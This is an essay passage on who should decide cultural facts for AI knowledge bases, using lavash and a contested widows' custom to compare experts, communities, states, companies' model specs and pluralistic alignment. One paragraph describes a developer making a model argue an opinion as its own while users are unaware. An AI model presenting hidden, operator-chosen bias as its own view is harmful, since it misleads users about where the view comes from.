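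Withholding entries also conflicts with how researchers measure quality. Coverage is the share of relevant cultural facts that a knowledge base contains, so every withheld custom lowers the score. A developer who competes on coverage therefore has a reason to ignore the community's wishes. A fairer measure would leave withheld entries out of the total. The knowledge base could also keep an empty entry stating that the community has chosen not to publish, which might make the model less likely to invent an answer. Some communities may object even to this, because an empty entry reveals that something is being withheld.

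The hardest question is who speaks for a group whose members disagree. The CARE principles give authority to peoples collectively and let each people decide how to exercise it. In the mountain community, a council of elders might approve an entry stating that widows stay away from weddings, then withhold the widows' objections as a private matter. A vote would have the same result, because the widows' side has only 20 percent.

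One reply is to separate the right to withhold knowledge from the right to speak for everyone. The council could keep a sacred ceremony out of the knowledge base but could not delete what a widow says about her own life. Each statement would carry the name of whoever approved it, and the widows could add their own statements beside the council's. Some cases will be harder, such as when a member wants to publish something the others consider sacred.

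The argument for community control is also weaker for powerful groups. The administrators who filled Croatian Wikipedia with nationalist history belonged to the public they claimed to represent. A right to withhold knowledge can protect a small people from exploitation, but a nation with its own government and press could use the same right to hide its crimes.

For lavash, "the people described" include both Armenians and Azerbaijanis. Armenians can explain how they bake it in a clay oven called a tonir, and Azerbaijanis can describe their own practice, but this doesn't give either people the right to decide that the bread isn't part of the other's cuisine.

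### States and UNESCO's lists

Governments can negotiate and sign treaties with one another, which a people without a recognised government usually cannot do. Voters in a democracy can also remove their government, but nobody elects Wikipedia's editors to represent a country. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, relies on governments for its lists of intangible heritage, which cover living traditions such as crafts, festivals and cooking.

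Under a 2003 treaty, only a member state can nominate a tradition, and it must show that the communities concerned took part and consented. A panel of experts and non-governmental organisations assesses the nomination. A committee of 24 states then decides, and it can overrule the panel.

In 2014 the committee listed lavash, which Armenia had nominated, as an expression of culture in Armenia. Two years later it listed a tradition of making and sharing flatbread, including lavash, that Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey had nominated together. A developer who read only one of these listings would either file lavash under Armenia alone or leave Armenia out.

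Neither listing establishes who invented or owns lavash. By listing a tradition, UNESCO recognises that communities in the nominating country practise it and regard it as their heritage. The listing gives that country no exclusive right to the name or the recipe, and other countries can nominate the same tradition. Governments often treat a listing as a victory anyway. When UNESCO listed Ukrainian borscht cooking in 2022, Ukraine's culture minister announced that his country had won the war over borscht.

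The weakness is that states don't represent everyone who lives in them. A minority whose government dislikes it can't nominate anything by itself. The consent rule is meant to stop governments from speaking over communities, but the government prepares the file that shows consent. A state can also impose a name quickly for its own reasons, as happened with the Library's new headings for the Gulf of Mexico and Denali.

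Another limit is that the treaty covers only heritage compatible with international human rights agreements, so the custom that keeps widows away from weddings might not qualify, even if the government wanted to nominate it. That rule is sensible for a list that honours traditions, but a knowledge base is meant to inform people, and a traveller or a social worker may need to know about a custom that nobody should celebrate.

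### The company that runs the model

In practice, the company already has the last word on what its model does, because it trains the model and sets rules that other people's instructions can't override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a public framework and for AI that more people can understand and help shape. Anyone can read the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and object to it. Most developers didn't offer that when they decided such matters privately.

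The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts questions by type, and the type largely determines the answer:

| Type of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | rely on the best-supported evidence |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance |
| Fundamental human rights violation | Should slavery be legal? | state clearly that it is wrong |

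The age of lavash is a factual question, but whether lavash is "Armenian" depends partly on what people mean by the word. The widows' custom could be classed as a moral question or as a violation of rights. Whoever chooses the category mostly decides what the model will answer, so the company's power over categories matters as much as its power over individual replies.

Where views differ, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. For the custom, it could be acceptance within the community, which is split 80 to 20 percent, or acceptance worldwide, where opinion might be heavily against the custom.

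A worked example in the same edition resembles the widows' case. A user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law, explains why communities value it, and notes that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. The approved answer is respectful and informative, but it doesn't mention whether any critics live in those communities. An answer about the widows in the same style could leave out that most of them reject the custom.

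These rules are also defaults that others can change. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model argues against it as if the opinion were its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A tour operator could have the model describe lavash as purely Armenian or purely Azerbaijani in the same way. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where other companies' customisation must not introduce biases that keep users from forming an informed opinion.

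*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a perspective, and it shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks people want to hear. By that standard, a question written in Armenian about lavash is not a request for the Armenian side. Under the new edition, the model should also follow relevant social norms by default, but this helps little when a community disagrees about the norm.

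Another passage limits the company's own model. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model undermines a person's agency by privately deciding what they "really" want. So a chatbot should not assume that the widow secretly wants to defy the custom, or that she would obey it if she thought longer. Mowshowitz thinks the new edition is similar to the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

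Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default. An operator, meaning a business that builds on the Claude model, can turn this default off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. For difficult requests, the document lists values that Claude must weigh, "in no particular order", including people's autonomy, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. A defender of the widows' custom could appeal to the community's self-determination, and a critic to the protection of widows. The list by itself doesn't settle which should prevail.

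Anthropic also suggests imagining 1,000 people who send the same message, because Claude's way of answering is more like a policy than a single choice. The company applies this mainly to requests that could cause harm, but it suits cultural disputes too. Among 1,000 people who ask where lavash comes from, some will be Armenian, some Azerbaijani, and most will be interested only in baking it. An answer that all of them could accept would describe the bread first and mention the rival claims briefly.

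### Can anyone appeal against a company?

A company that writes the rules, trains the model and judges complaints answers only to courts, regulators and customers. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes legal criticism that the sources of Anthropic's guidelines, and their order of priority, are unclear. The critics also ask whether loyalty to Anthropic could affect Claude's answers to researchers who examine the company, but they welcome the decision to publish the constitution.

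An independent appeals body could have the last word. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions and whose rulings serve as precedents. Facebook users know when their posts disappear and have a reason to appeal, but the widows will never see what a chatbot tells a stranger about their community. An appeals body for models would therefore have to accept complaints from the people a model describes as well as from its users, and it would need test questions to find out how the model usually answers.

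Companies can also ask the public. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review its models' behaviour on sensitive subjects, then adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 for each of the other countries. A group of 37 is too small to show how opinion divides within a country, and it would be unlikely to include anyone from the mountain community. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is again asking people where they disagree with the 2026 edition. The company still decides which objections to accept.

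### When the company also writes the encyclopedia

With Grokipedia, a company controls the entries as well as the model's behaviour. Elon Musk, who had accused Wikipedia of political bias, launched it in October 2025 through his company xAI. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that xAI's Grok model writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest corrections for review but can't edit an article directly.

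The first version, which had 885,279 entries, still depended heavily on volunteers. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the articles collected for the study were largely derived from English Wikipedia. These were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. The other articles were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

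Some of that difference comes from length, since Grokipedia's articles are longer and have twice as many sources, which gives them more chances to include a bad one. But Grokipedia also had a lower share of reliable sources, which length can't explain. Many of the reliability ratings came from Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias. Grokipedia did rely more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources, and less on news sites.

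The two sites seem to attract different contributors. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) scored pages by how active their editors were and found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two sites' scores for pages with at least two edits on each. However, the study covers a short period after Grokipedia introduced editing, and Grokipedia's contributors may have changed since then.

For disputed entries, Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ mainly in what a critic can do. An Azerbaijani who thinks Wikipedia's article on lavash is one-sided can change it and argue with anyone who reverts the change. On Grokipedia, the same person can only submit a correction and wait. This process is simpler, but an error Grok learned in training can end up in an article, which Grok may then use as a source.

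### Should nobody have the last word?

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect people's different values. The labels below are theirs, and the examples apply them to a user who asks whether a widow may attend her sister's wedding:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | sets out the range of reasonable answers | "Most people there expect a widow to stay away for a year, but about a fifth reject the custom." |
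| Steerable | answers from a perspective that someone has chosen | "From the elders' point of view, she should wait." |
| Distributional | matches the proportions of answers in a population | "She should wait" in about 80 of 100 conversations, and "She may go" in about 20 |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a public will tolerate. Distributional answers suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but they work poorly for advice, because a widow would get one answer or the other by chance. A steerable answer is useful if the user knows whose perspective it presents, but a user who always chooses the same perspective may never learn that there is another.

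The case for pluralism is strongest when people disagree about values and no further evidence would bring them together. No expert or government can show that the widows are wrong to reject the custom. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Few will object if that person excludes the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but excluding the widows' view would silence the people most affected. Supporters can reply that ruling out a baseless claim is a smaller power than choosing a winner, and that a public rule can limit that power. Such a rule might admit any view held by a stated share of the group or by the people whom the custom restricts. Current models may also need more than an instruction to present several views, since such instructions barely changed their reports in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

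A model could also look for a compromise. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, researchers trained models to answer like people in eight countries and had them negotiate in pairs on 457 contested questions. In each round, each model proposed the guideline with the highest score on this formula:

U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how close a proposal stays to the proposing culture's original position, acceptance is how close it comes to the other side's, and novelty rewards proposals that don't repeat earlier ones. The negotiation ends when neither side can raise its score with a new guideline.

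When the American and Thai models held an ordinary debate instead, the results shifted towards the values of English-speaking countries. The formula produced results closer to the middle. Across seven pairs of countries, its compromises scored 84 percent for acceptance, compared with about 40 percent for two simpler methods. But the scores came from the models' own predictions and text comparisons, so they don't show that any Thai or American would accept the result. A midpoint can also be absurd, such as a compromise of six months between staying away from weddings for a year and not staying away at all, when nobody in the mountain community might follow a six-month rule.

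### Facts, categories and use

Each answer would probably treat the two cases differently:

| Who decides | Lavash | The widows' custom |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | listed wherever there is evidence that people make it | a majority custom, with the survey's figures |
| Volunteers | the wording that survives on each language's page | included if a published source describes it |
| The people described | each people describes its own bread | what the community's representatives approve, possibly nothing |
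| States | one listing for Armenia and another for five other countries | left out if the government finds it embarrassing |
| The company | rival claims reported, unless a developer chooses a side | no stance, unless the company sees a violation of rights |
| Nobody | several accounts, or the one the user asks for | both views, or the one the user asks for |

The answers are easier to reconcile for lavash because the bread can be placed in two cuisines, and Armenians lose only exclusivity if the entry also credits Azerbaijanis. The custom is harder because it is a rule, and most of the people who have to obey it don't support it.

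Whoever can show the best evidence should have the last word on facts, with a public way to challenge it. A council can reasonably refuse to publish a ceremony, but if 20 percent of people oppose a practice, the council's approval of a 5 percent figure doesn't make that figure correct. A government's statement is good evidence of what the government claims, but it is often weak evidence of anything else. Experts are useful for settling facts, and so are volunteers if enough of them know the subject.

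Groups have a stronger claim over categories, since what counts as Armenian cuisine depends partly on what Armenians eat and regard as theirs. That claim doesn't extend to what neighbouring groups may include in their own categories. Where members disagree about the boundary of the group itself, an entry can record who drew it and keep the alternative, though this complicates searches.

Whoever writes an entry, the company will still control how a model uses it. A knowledge base can limit this power a little by marking entries as disputed or withheld, so that outsiders can test whether the model follows the marks. It can also make better answers possible by including dissenting views. If a widow asks about her sister's wedding and the entry contains only the majority's view, she won't learn from the model that most other widows reject the custom.
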